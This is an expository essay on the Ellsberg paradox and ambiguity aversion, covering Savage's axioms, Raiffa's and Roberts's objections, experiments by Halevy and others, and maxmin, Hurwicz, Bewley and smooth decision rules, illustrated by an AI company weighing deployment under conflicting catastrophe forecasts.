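The people who kept their choices did not explain them by the size of the prizes or by how likely each colour was. Ellsberg concluded that they were responding to the quality of their information about the likelihoods. He called this quality "ambiguity" and said it depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information".

Ellsberg included unanimity, so disagreement among experts was part of his original argument. He expected ambiguity to be high where different people's expectations differ widely, as with the results of research and development, the performance of a new President or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, notes that Ellsberg's doctoral thesis has an even closer parallel to the dispute about AI. In it, Ellsberg imagines a panel of intelligence experts advising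 the President on Soviet weapons. Each expert gives a precise probability distribution, and no two distributions agree.

Ellsberg asserted that conflicting information has the same effect as scanty information, but his two urn problems demonstrate the effect only for scanty information. Neither problem includes conflicting claims about what an urn contains.

Ellsberg separated two judgments about evidence. The first is how strongly it supports one probability distribution over another. A person can use this to weight the distributions and combine them into a best estimate, as the company did to get 2.108%. The second is how far the evidence as a whole can be trusted to support any estimate. Ellsberg agreed with Savage that the best estimate should already include everything relevant to likelihood, so the second judgment can't be used to correct it. But he thought this judgment could still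 affect what people choose.

He illustrated the difference with an American who knows nothing about cricket. This person could bet calmly on which team will bat first if a coin toss decides it, but Ellsberg would not be surprised if they violated Savage's axioms when forced to bet heavily on England to win the match.

### A rule that gives extra weight to the worst reasonable forecast

Several decision rules for people who know nothing about the probabilities already existed in 1961. One is to choose the act with the best worst outcome, and another is to rank acts by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes. Neither explains the common choices, because every bet in the urn problems pays $0 at worst and $100 at best. Ellsberg therefore adapted an idea from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, and used each act's worst expected utility instead of its worst outcome.

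In his rule, a person first discards the probability distributions that seem unreasonable, and then forms a best estimate. For each act x, est(x) is its expected utility on the best estimate and min(x) is its lowest expected utility on any reasonable distribution. The person chooses the act with the highest value of

ρ × est(x) + (1 − ρ) × min(x),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number from 0 to 1 that represents confidence in the best estimate. If ρ is 1, the person maximises expected utility in the usual way. If it is 0, only the worst reasonable expected utility counts.

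For the three-colour urn, Ellsberg gave $100 a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0. He took equal probabilities for the three colours as the best estimate, and counted every possible division of the 60 balls as reasonable. He calculated the index with ρ at 1/4, and again with ρ at 3/4 for someone who has become more confident after drawing a sample.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Expected utility on best estimate | Index if ρ = 1/4 | Index if ρ = 3/4 |
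|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II: black | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| III: red or yellow | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| IV: black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases the person prefers I to II and IV to III, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. The same is true for any ρ below 1, but the gaps shrink as confidence rises.

In the running example, the best estimate gives deployment an expected utility of 0.5784. If the company considers both 0.12% and 20% reasonable, the lowest expected utility is −3. Not deploying is worth 0 whichever forecast is right, so the company should deploy only if

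0.5784ρ − 3(1 − ρ) > 0.

This requires ρ to be above 3/3.5784, or about 0.84. With ρ at 0.9 the index is 0.22 and the company deploys, while with ρ at 0.75 it is −0.32 and the company does not. Ellsberg treated ρ as a fact about the person choosing, which they can state or an observer can infer from their choices. The company therefore can't use his rule to work out how confident it ought to be.

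The answer also depends on which forecasts the company considers reasonable. Suppose it keeps the same best estimate but decides it cannot rule out a forecast of 99%, the figure Roman Yampolskiy has given for AI risk. The lowest expected utility is then −18.8, and the company should deploy only if ρ is above 0.97.

A refusal to deploy would not by itself violate Savage's postulates, because the company might put the probability of catastrophe above 5%. As in the urn problems, it takes more than one choice to reveal a violation. Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the company does not deploy, but a rival is about to deploy an identical system. Someone offers the company a contract that costs 0.04 units of utility and pays 1 unit if the rival's system causes a catastrophe. A company that puts the probability above 4% should accept. But for this contract the worst reasonable forecast is 0.12%, and Ellsberg's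 index is about −0.023, so the company refuses. No single probability fits both refusals, because the first implies a probability of at least 5% and the second implies one of at most 4%.

### Does the rule count the worst cases twice?

Ellsberg expected supporters of Savage to find this exasperating, and he wrote an argument between one of them and a cautious person who follows the rule. The supporter complains that the cautious person is counting the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already gives them the weight that the evidence justifies. In the supporter's view, people who have a distribution that reflects everything they know should use it and stop complaining about how little they know.

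The cautious person replies that the best estimate rests on very little evidence. They would act on it if they were "betting with pennies", but when the stakes are important they want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. The rule favors acts whose expected utility doesn't depend much on which reasonable probability distribution is right, as long as they don't give up too much expected utility under the best estimate.

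The supporter is right about the arithmetic. In the running example, the 20% forecast already has 10% of the weight. When the company considers deployment with ρ at 0.8, Ellsberg's rule treats that forecast as if it had 28%. The company can use 28% without the rule if it believes that weight is right, but if it believes 10% is right, following the rule means acting on a weight it thinks is wrong.

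This is a good objection to someone who follows the rule because they expect the worst, but Ellsberg's cautious person only chooses as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they think. The extra weight goes to the 20% forecast when the company considers deploying, and to the 0.12% forecast when it considers the contract on its rival, so it can't be a hidden belief about how likely a catastrophe is. To show that the cautious person is wrong, the supporter has to assume that beliefs about likelihood can affect a choice only through a single set of probabilities, which is the point in dispute.

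The cautious person's reply has weaknesses too. The remark about pennies suggests that people should be more cautious when more is at stake, but the rule does not make them more cautious. If every utility is multiplied by a thousand, so are both parts of the index, and the ranking of the acts stays the same unless ρ falls. But Ellsberg said that ρ depends on the person's information, which does not change with the size of the bet.

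The reply also describes what the rule does without showing that people who follow it do better. Ellsberg claimed only that he saw no obvious reason why they should do worse in the long run. He pointed out that the rule does not lead to circular preferences or to choosing an act when another is clearly better. He admitted that the case for the rule was not "uniquely compelling" and that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised questions for him.

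### Raiffa's coin toss

Raiffa's reply appeared in the same journal issue as Ellsberg's paper. He confirmed that most of his students preferred I to II and IV to III, and that many did not want to change their choices after he explained the sure-thing principle. He then offered them two options, each using a fair coin to select one of the original bets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Bet I (red) | Bet IV (black or yellow) |
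| Option B | Bet II (black) | Bet III (red or yellow) |

A student who prefers I to II and IV to III gets the bet they prefer from option A whichever way the coin lands, so it seems they should prefer A to B. But Raiffa then asked what each option pays for each colour of ball.

| Ball | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 on heads, $0 on tails | $0 on heads, $100 on tails |
| Black | $0 on heads, $100 on tails | $100 on heads, $0 on tails |
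| Yellow | $0 on heads, $100 on tails | $0 on heads, $100 on tails |

Both options give an even chance of $100, whatever the colour. Raiffa said they were therefore objectively identical and nobody should prefer one to the other. He could find no fault in the reasoning that led from the original choices to a preference for A, so he urged his students to change those choices.

Ellsberg answered in his 1962 thesis, published in 2001 as *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*. He agreed that the two options are equally good, but denied that anyone who prefers I to II and IV to III must prefer A to B. Bets II and III are each ambiguous, but their ambiguities cancel out, because II gets better and III gets worse as the number of black balls rises. With ρ at 1/4, II is worth 0.5 and III is worth 2.5, an average of 1.5. But a coin toss between them is worth 3, because its expected utility is 3 however many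 black balls there are.

Raiffa had said that A was better "by strict dominance", and Ellsberg thought this misused the term. In Raiffa's book with Duncan Luce, one act dominates another if people prefer its outcome in every state of nature. A does not meet this definition, because a state here includes both the coin and the ball, and if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, option B pays $100 and option A pays nothing.

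Raiffa's argument therefore relies on a principle much like the one Ellsberg was questioning. Raiffa assumed that someone who would prefer A's bet whichever way the coin lands should prefer A before the toss, as Savage had reasoned in his example of the businessman and the election. Someone who rejects this kind of reasoning for ambiguous bets can consistently reject it here too.

The coin is more persuasive when people can choose their own colour. Raiffa's students would first offer, for example, $35 for a bet on the colour of their choice from the known urn, and only $5 for the same bet on the unknown one. But they could choose the colour by tossing a coin, which would give them an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contained. Raiffa reported that they eventually offered the same amount for both, and Ellsberg thought they were right to. But in Ellsberg's own problem, people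 couldn't choose both the urn and the colour. He guessed that the same students would return to their low offers if they could bet only on red.

John Pratt, another statistician, asked what happens after the coin has landed. In a simplified form of his example, the coin decides whether a person will bet on red or on black, and the person must choose beforehand which urn to use for each colour. Either urn, used for both colours, gives an even chance of winning. If the person chooses the unknown urn and the coin selects red, they then hold a bet on red from the unknown urn. Someone with the usual preferences should be willing to pay a dollar to switch that bet to the known urn, so they would do better to choose the known urn in the first place.

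Ellsberg replied that after the toss he would not pay the dollar. He valued a bet on red more if he got it through a coin toss that could have given him black than if someone had just offered it to him. He said this was not because he suspected a trick. He would confidently predict what share of a long series of coin-toss bets he would win, but not what share of bets on red from unknown urns. He thought a similar feeling might partly explain why statisticians like to choose samples at random, a practice for which Savage found no formal reason in his own theory.

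This answer avoids the contradiction, but it is harder to defend than the original choices. The coin's landing gives no information about the urn. Someone who got the bet on red through a coin toss will win in exactly the same cases as someone who was offered it directly. Ellsberg has to say that the bets can differ in value because of a result that didn't happen.

A company deciding whether to deploy could not remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. If it deployed on heads and did nothing on tails, its expected utility would be 0.488 if the 0.12% forecast is right and −1.5 if the 20% forecast is. To cancel the ambiguity, it would need an alternative that does well when deployment does badly, as bet III does well when bet II does badly, but doing nothing is worth 0 whichever forecast is right.

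### Mistakes or deliberate choices?

In 1963 the statistician Harry Roberts argued that people violate Savage's axioms because they make mistakes or misinterpret the problem, and that they would stop if someone corrected them. This is plausible for some people. For example, anyone who suspects that the experimenter has rigged the unknown urn against them is not answering the question Ellsberg asked.

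Ellsberg replied that his paper was about "deliberate violators", people who understand the axioms, see that their choices conflict with them and keep the choices anyway. Evidence about careless or confused people therefore does not count against his claim. But the claim is hard to test, because a critic can always suggest that someone who sticks with such choices hasn't yet understood the problem.

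Reports also conflict on whether reflection changes people's preferences. Raiffa said that his arguments persuaded students to change their minds. The economist William Fellner had independently found a similar preference for known odds. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) quotes a letter from Savage's archive in which Fellner told Savage that many very intelligent people kept this preference even after he had presented both sides impartially. Some of Raiffa's success may therefore have come from presenting only one side, although neither he nor Fellner ran a controlled comparison.

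### What Savage thought

Savage himself was Ellsberg's most surprising example of someone who deliberately violated the theory. Ellsberg tested him in February 1958 and, in his 1961 paper, listed him among the people who wanted to keep their choices after reconsidering them. He added that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

The only direct evidence for this is Ellsberg's own account, but Savage had opportunities to deny it and apparently never did. In March 1962 Bruno de Finetti asked Savage whether he had read the paper in which Ellsberg accused him of inconsistency. Savage answered that he had, and that he had discussed it thoroughly with Ellsberg, whom he found intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject. He wrote that there might be a grain of truth in the argument, but that he found it very hard to clear his own head about it.

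Savage had reacted differently ten years earlier, when the economist Maurice Allais caught him violating his own axioms in a problem where all the probabilities were known. He reconsidered, reversed his choice and explained in his 1954 book that he had corrected an error. He published no such explanation for Ellsberg's urns, and no systematic reply to the paper. He only listed the 1961 papers as an important line of dissent in the bibliography for the second edition of his book.

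In May 1962 Savage wrote to Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not seem to him an advance on his own theory as an account of how people should decide, which was what interested him. Later that month Ellsberg sent Savage the thesis and described it as a 400-page letter designed to change his mind. In June 1963 Savage admitted in a letter to Fellner that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though still almost the best he knew how to propose. He did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones.

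Zappia concludes that Savage was more open to revising his theory than his published work suggests. Savage was trying to persuade sceptical statisticians to use subjective probabilities at all, so he had little reason to publicise doubts about them. But the letters do not show that he accepted Ellsberg's argument. He defended his theory mainly by saying that nobody had produced a better one. That was a reason to keep using it, but it did not show that people who preferred the known urn were mistaken.

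In July 1963 Savage told Fellner that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". Most economists sided with Raiffa, and interest in Ellsberg's problems faded. Savage died in 1971, and theorists did not offer alternatives with axioms as precise as his until the 1980s.

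## What do experiments show about ambiguity and disagreeing experts?

Neither Roberts nor Ellsberg had much evidence about whether people violate Savage's postulates by mistake or on purpose. Later researchers tested larger groups and often paid people according to their choices. They also tested whether conflicting information affects people in the same way as scanty information, which Ellsberg had only asserted.

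### Do people change their choices after hearing the arguments?

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested 29 people on problems where the sure-thing principle rules out certain pairs of choices. Each person then read an argument against the choices they had made, whether those obeyed or violated the principle, and chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common response. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, so this is only weak evidence that people reject the principle on reflection.

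One of the problems, from Maurice Allais, involves no ambiguity. People choose between two lotteries, one safer than the other, that each use 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 pay the same in both, so the sure-thing principle requires people to ignore them. But people often prefer the safer lottery when those tickets pay a good prize and the riskier one when they pay nothing.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated this part of the experiment online with 147 people, who each received the result of one of their choices, picked at random. At first 60 people violated the principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's argument. The total number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched. Some may have switched just to please the experimenters, but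 that doesn't explain why the argument for the principle persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did. Since both arguments changed many people's choices, Raiffa's students may well have been responding partly to hearing only one side.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, obtained results more favourable to Savage. They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of those people then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices to follow the principle, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither.

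The two results may differ because the researchers presented the principle differently. People may find a general rule attractive and still reject what it requires in a particular case, especially if someone gives them a good argument for the exception. Both experiments are evidence about whether people accept the sure-thing principle, but they used lotteries with known odds, so they don't show how people would respond to the same arguments when the odds are unknown.

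Ambiguity may not be the main cause of some violations. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment where people could learn about the unknown probabilities. If ambiguity caused the violations, they should have become rarer as people learned more, but they did not. This is a problem for rules like Ellsberg's, under which a person who becomes fully confident in one set of probabilities returns to maximising expected utility.

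### Do people dislike ambiguity or fail to multiply probabilities?

A person can think of the unknown urn as a lottery with two stages. The first determines what the urn contains, and the second determines which ball is drawn. If both colours are equally likely overall, the chance of winning is 50%, the same as for the known urn. Someone who doesn't combine the two stages might prefer the known urn because its odds are easier to see.

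In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested whether this explains ambiguity aversion by offering people bets on four urns. Each urn contained ten balls, and each person chose which colour to bet on.

| Urn | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red and 5 black |
| 2 | unknown |
| 3 | a random draw sets the number of red balls, with 0 to 10 equally likely |
| 4 | 10 red or 10 black, equally likely |

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a 50% chance of winning, and people know the odds at every stage. Savage's theory therefore implies that people should value these urns equally. Ellsberg's rule implies the same if they are fully confident in the stated odds, but it allows them to value urn 2, the only ambiguous urn, less.

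In the main experiment, 104 people could win two Canadian dollars on each urn. Halevy repeated it with 38 students and prizes of $20, to check whether the small stakes had made people careless. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and a computer made a random offer. If the offer was higher than their price, they received the offer, and otherwise they kept the bet. Most people do best under this method by stating what the bet is worth to them, but it can be inaccurate for people who don't combine probabilities in the usual way.

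Across both experiments, 23 of the 142 people gave urns 1, 3 and 4, which had known odds, the same price, as someone who combined the stages correctly would. Of these 23, 22 also gave urn 2 that price. Of the 114 people who priced urns 1 and 2 differently, 113 did not give urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price. Halevy concluded that failing to combine known probabilities is the underlying factor in Ellsberg's paradox, and that any theory of ambiguity aversion should also account for this failure.

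These results matter for the dispute about rationality because most people would regard a failure to combine known odds as a mistake. Ellsberg defended his cautious person by citing the quality of their information, but the information about urns 3 and 4 is complete. If people avoid the unknown urn for the same reason that they misprice urns 3 and 4, their choices give little support to the rule that others should avoid ambiguity.

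Still, the correlation does not show that one tendency causes the other, since a general dislike of complicated bets could produce both. The classification may also exaggerate the connection, because people counted as combining the odds or as indifferent to ambiguity only if they named exactly equal prices. A careful person could easily meet both standards, while someone who named prices carelessly would probably meet neither.

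### Why might people dislike a spread when the odds are known?

Halevy found two patterns, about equally common, among the people who priced the urns differently. Some valued urns 1 and 4 equally but valued urn 3 differently, which suggests that they had difficulty only when there was real uncertainty at both stages. Others valued urn 1 most, then urn 3, then urn 4, so their prices fell as the possible contents became more extreme.

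Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp had suggested an explanation for the second pattern in 2005. Suppose a person bets on red twice, replacing the ball after the first draw. The chance of losing both bets is 25% with urn 1, 35% with urn 3, and 50% with urn 4, where if the first ball is black, all the others are too. The average winnings are the same, but a risk-averse person has good reason to prefer urn 1. Halevy and Feltkamp proposed that people learn this preference in everyday life, where they often face the same unknown probability more than once, and then apply it to a single bet, even though the chance of winning is then the same with each urn.

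If this explanation is right, ambiguity aversion is a sensible habit that people sometimes apply in the wrong situations. For an AI company, it would matter whether the choice is about a single deployment or commits the company to many deployments with the same unknown risk. In the second case, Savage's theory could justify concern about the spread, but the spread can also count in favour of going ahead, as the example of ten deployments showed.

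### A weaker link among engineers

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) tested whether Halevy's result also holds for people with strong mathematical training. Of the 115 participants, 75 were engineering students at an elite French graduate school and 40 were students of other subjects from various universities. Participants could win €50 on an urn with two balls. To fill the ambiguous urn, one participant drew two balls from a bag of 12 red and black balls in unknown proportion, without showing anyone their colours. Participants had little reason to suspect a trick, because even the experimenter didn't know what the urn contained and they chose their own winning colours.

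| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Combined known odds, indifferent to ambiguity | 22 | 13 |
| Combined known odds, not indifferent | 1 | 4 |
| Did not combine known odds, indifferent to ambiguity | 6 | 17 |
| Did not combine known odds, not indifferent | 113 | 81 |

The two attitudes were still related, but much less closely. More than half of the people who were indifferent to ambiguity failed to combine the known odds, which suggests that a person can be indifferent to ambiguity without being able to combine odds. Four of the 17 people who combined the odds correctly still avoided the ambiguous urn, and all four were among the 11 engineers who combined them correctly. Engineers were also less likely than the other students to be indifferent to ambiguity (20% compared with 37.5%).

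This is some evidence that ambiguity aversion is not only a failure of arithmetic, but the crucial group contains just four people. A 2012 follow-up by Halevy, which Abdellaoui and colleagues cite, is more informative. Between 20% and 30% of participants were still not indifferent to ambiguity after learning how to combine the probabilities. Lack of skill can't easily explain their choices, and these participants are closer to the people Ellsberg had in mind.

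Earlier experiments also suggest that unknown odds have their own effect on people's choices. In 1992 Michele Bernasconi and Graham Loomes used a version of the three-colour problem in which a lottery with known odds determined how many balls were black. Fewer people made Ellsberg's choices than typically do when the proportion is unknown. In 2002 Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin compared urns like the first three in Halevy's table and found that people's attitude to the third was between their attitudes to the other two. If people disliked the unknown urn only because it had two stages, adding known odds for the first stage should not have made it more attractive.

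*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with students and policymakers. When both stages of a bet were simple and had known odds, most participants combined them correctly. The link between people's attitudes to ambiguity and how they treated two-stage bets was much stronger when they had to judge the first-stage odds themselves. Expert disagreement resembles these subjective bets more than it resembles Halevy's third and fourth urns, because nobody can tell the company the true odds that the sceptics are right.

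The way a risk is described can change how people value it, even when the odds are known. In a separate experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, 94 students valued an 11/12 chance of €50 at €37.74 on average. They valued the same chance at only €34.72 when it came from drawing two balls from an urn and then one ball from those two. The difference was €1.93 for an even chance and €0.66 for a 1/12 chance. If company directors respond similarly, they might view a deployment less favorably when shown two weighted forecasts than when shown the equivalent overall probability of 2.108%. The company should show directors both versions, so that they can tell whether they object to the disagreement or just haven't calculated the average.

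### Do people treat conflicting experts differently?

Disagreement can affect a decision by changing how much people believe each expert. Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, surveyed people about environmental risks for which sources gave different estimates. He found that people gave disproportionate weight to the more alarming estimate rather than simply averaging them.

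In the running example, such a tendency could determine the company's decision. The directors would choose not to deploy if they gave the 20% forecast 25% of the weight when they thought it deserved only 10%. But a person might give the higher estimate extra weight without being averse to ambiguity, because they reasonably think that an industry has a reason to understate the risks it creates. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would also have to offer a bet that pays if the harm occurs. Someone who believes the alarming estimate should find that bet attractive, while someone who dislikes ambiguity might refuse it.

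Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, asked whether people distinguish conflict from vagueness. Two experts are vague but agree if both say that a probability is between 1% and 3%, whereas they conflict if one says 1% and the other says 3%. In three studies, people generally preferred vague, agreeing sources to precise, conflicting ones, and they considered the conflicting sources less credible.

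That preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly divided when it was bad. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely or a good one was unlikely. People may prefer disagreement in these cases because it leaves more hope than two experts agreeing that the situation looks bad. Smithson's findings support Ellsberg's claim that disagreement affects people's choices, but they count against treating it as just another form of missing information. They also give no reason to expect that people will always be more cautious when experts disagree about a catastrophe.

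### What do insurers charge when experts disagree?

Insurers routinely price uncertain losses, so their answers are less likely to reflect unfamiliarity with probability. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and even more when the uncertainty came from conflicting experts rather than an imprecise forecast.

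Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) then tested insurers in the United States on the same three situations in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* In one, the probability was well established. In another, the experts agreed on a range but not on a single figure, and in the third, two groups of experts each gave a precise figure that the other disputed. Insurers again charged more when the probability was uncertain. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge most when the experts disagreed, but for house fires they charged less when the experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

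Insurers could charge these higher prices without violating Savage's theory. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with the same chance of a claim, and claims are independent once that chance is known. In the first case, the insurer thinks the chance is exactly 1%. In the second, it thinks the chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. In the third, experts conflict, and it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The insurer expects 100 claims in each case, but the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 10 in the first, 31 in the second and 51 in the third. It needs more money in reserve when experts conflict because the chance of a claim on every policy depends on which expert is right. Ordinary risk aversion would then justify a higher price.

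This could explain why insurers charged more for conflict about floods and hurricanes, but not why they charged less for conflict about fires. Conflict may also have changed what insurers believed about the experts. Perhaps they thought that experts disagreed about a hurricane because the problem was difficult, but that if two groups disagreed about a house fire, one had probably made a mistake. The experiments show that the type of disagreement affects prices, but not how much of the effect comes from beliefs about the risk and how much from an attitude to ambiguity itself.

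### Are policymakers averse to ambiguity?

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) tested people attending the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The policymakers among them were generally averse to ambiguity, and the results indicated that this was not necessarily because they failed to combine probabilities. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* probably covers some of the same participants, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

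This result makes it harder to dismiss ambiguity aversion as limited to inexperienced students. It also gives scientific advisers reason to expect that many policymakers will respond to disagreement between forecasts, even if the advisers think only the average matters. However, the policymakers were choosing between bets with prizes for themselves, and they might decide differently when acting for a country.

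### Can experiments show how people ought to choose?

Savage and Ellsberg agreed that a careless choice is weak evidence of how one ought to choose. Savage thought a person tests his postulates by finding choices of their own that conflict with them and deciding which choice to correct. Ellsberg preferred hypothetical questions to experiments with real bets because he wanted people to have time to think about the consequences and revise their answers.

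Most experiments do not meet this standard. Halevy recorded the prices people named, but did not ask the 113 people who violated both conditions whether they wanted to keep those prices after seeing the conflict. Their answers are good evidence against expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but they do not show how many people would defend their choices. The experiments in which people read arguments or learned to combine the odds come closer to meeting it, and in each, a substantial share of participants did not adopt the behaviour Savage recommended.

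The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks such evidence is relevant to what is rational. He proposes showing people the analysis of their choices and seeing whether they regret those choices. On his view, if people understand the argument for a postulate and are still comfortable violating it, the violation is not irrational for them. But people may also persist because they haven't understood the argument, so experimenters would have to check for this before drawing Gilboa's conclusion.

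Baron, who uses expected utility as a standard for judging decisions, has argued that researchers should not derive a standard from people's choices or opinions, because they could not then use it to identify common biases. A majority might approve of a mistake even after thinking about it, just as a majority might accept a bad proof. Baron would choose the standard by philosophical argument instead. Savage could not rely entirely on this reply, because he defended his postulates by inviting readers to find out whether they accepted them on reflection. Some people understand the postulates and still reject them, which shows that his invitation will not persuade everyone, though not that Savage should have rejected the postulates too.

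## How can a decision rule give weight to ambiguity?

Someone who understands Savage's postulates and still rejects one of them needs another way to choose. Economists have proposed several rules since the 1980s. Most start from a set of priors, which are the probability distributions that the decision-maker considers reasonable. In the running example, suppose this set contains every probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%. Deploying then has an expected utility between 0.976 and −3, while not deploying is worth 0. Expected utility theory recommends deploying, which has an expected utility of 0.58 because 90% of the weight is on the lower forecast. Several of the other rules recommend not deploying.

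### Judging an act by its worst forecast

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, considered a person who has too little information about Ellsberg's unknown urn to settle on one prior. This person keeps a set of priors, C, and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. If EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of an act f when p is the right probability distribution, the score of f is

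min EUₚ(f), over all p in C.

The person chooses the act with the highest score, so economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. Deploying scores −3 and not deploying scores 0, so the company does not deploy. The rule does not use the weights on the forecasts, so the company would make the same choice if it gave the 20% forecast one chance in a thousand of being right, as long as it kept that forecast in the set.

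The rule drops P2, the sure-thing principle, and replaces it with two weaker conditions. Under the first, a person who prefers f to g must also prefer f after mixing both in the same proportion with an act that pays the same in every state. For example, they must prefer a coin toss between f and a sure $10 to a coin toss between g and a sure $10. The usual independence axiom requires this for every third act, including one that does well exactly when f does badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this was too strong because it doesn't allow for hedging.

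The second condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, hedging with a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Raiffa's coin toss to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn is such a mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies both conditions, ranks all acts consistently and meets some technical requirements must choose as if they followed the maxmin rule with a utility scale and a set of priors.

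A common objection is that the rule is far too cautious. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a person who knows nothing about the unknown urn and so counts every mixture of its 100 balls as reasonable. The worst mixture has no black balls, so the person would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. Defenders reply that the set need not include every probability the evidence leaves open. A follower of Savage also goes beyond the evidence by choosing a single probability. Someone whose set runs from 40% to 60% values the unknown urn as if it had a 40% chance of paying, so they would prefer it to the urn with one black ball.

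This reply makes it harder to say what the set represents. Hill reports a theorem that, for two people with the same utility scale, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first person's set of priors contains the second's. Suppose one company uses 0.12% to 20% and refuses to deploy, while another uses 0.12% to 4% and deploys with a score of 0.2. An observer can't tell whether the second company has better information or just dislikes uncertainty less. In public policy, experts are supposed to supply the facts and elected representatives the values. If a scientific panel reports a set of priors and the government applies the maxmin rule to it, some of the panel's own caution may determine the policy.

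Some theorists also see giving up P2 as a serious drawback. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, accept that P2 is hard to dispute on its own. They reply that people should judge axioms by what they imply together, and that Savage's axioms require a person to treat a guess like a measured frequency. They compare P2 to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians thought indispensable for almost 2,000 years. In the 18th century Giovanni Saccheri tried to derive a contradiction from denying the postulate, and unintentionally took a first step towards a new geometry. The comparison is a good reason not to define rationality by one list of axioms, but it does not show that the maxmin rule is a good way to choose, since a consistent geometry can still be wrong for a given problem.

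### Mixing the worst case with the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less extreme criterion in 1951. In its modern form, a person gives a weight α to an act's lowest expected utility over the set of priors and the rest to its highest:

α × min EUₚ(f) + (1 − α) × max EUₚ(f).

Ellsberg's own rule mixed the worst case with a best estimate, whereas this one ignores everything between the two extremes. Deploying scores 0.976 − 3.976α, so the company should deploy only if α is below about 24.5%. Expected utility theory gives the same threshold for the weight on the 20% forecast, because with only two forecasts α takes the place of that weight. But α applies to whichever prior is worst for the act under consideration, so it is not a belief about which forecast is right.

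The mixed rule violates P2, as maxmin does, but it does not always require uncertainty aversion. This can be an advantage, because people are not always averse to ambiguity. Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there may be ten colours instead of two. An α of 60% fits both this preference and the aversion people tend to show with two colours. If winning is worth 1 and the unknown urn could contain anything, a bet on one colour from it scores 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 for a known chance of one half, but much more than the 0.1 for a known chance of one tenth.

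A board could choose α as a matter of policy, but it would have to settle the set of priors first, because the break-even value of α depends on that set. If the board extends the set to include a forecast of 30%, the break-even value falls from 24.5% to 16.3%. As with maxmin, a board would have difficulty inferring another company's set of priors from its decisions, since a wide set with a low α can produce the same choices as a narrow set with a high α.

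### Acting only when the priors agree

Truman Bewley took a different course in 1986. In his theory, a person prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility on every prior in the set:

EUₚ(f) ≥ EUₚ(g), for all p in C.

This unanimity rule keeps P2 but drops P1's requirement that a person be able to compare any two acts. Few people dispute the rankings it produces, since it is hard to defend an act that does worse on every reasonable prior. But it cannot rank deploying against not deploying, because each is better on some of the priors.

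Bewley added an inertia assumption, under which a person keeps to the status quo when two acts are incomparable. A company that has not yet deployed a system therefore holds back. But if it had deployed the same system last month and were now deciding whether to withdraw it, it would leave the system running, even with the same forecasts. The decision depends on which option counts as the status quo, which seems a poor basis for a choice about a catastrophe.

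The unanimity and maxmin rules can be used together. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two other economists, gives axioms under which both rules use the same set of priors. A choice is "objectively rational" if every prior supports it, and "subjectively rational" if it has the higher minimum expected utility. On this account, a company that refuses to deploy is only subjectively rational. It can't claim that the forecasts alone rule out deployment, and another company with the same forecasts could reasonably use a different rule to choose when the priors don't all support one option.

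### A gradual penalty for spread

Neither maxmin nor the unanimity rule uses the 90% and 10% weights, although the company may have good grounds for them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does. It calculates the expected utility of an act on each forecast, transforms each result with a function φ (the Greek letter phi), and then takes the weighted average:

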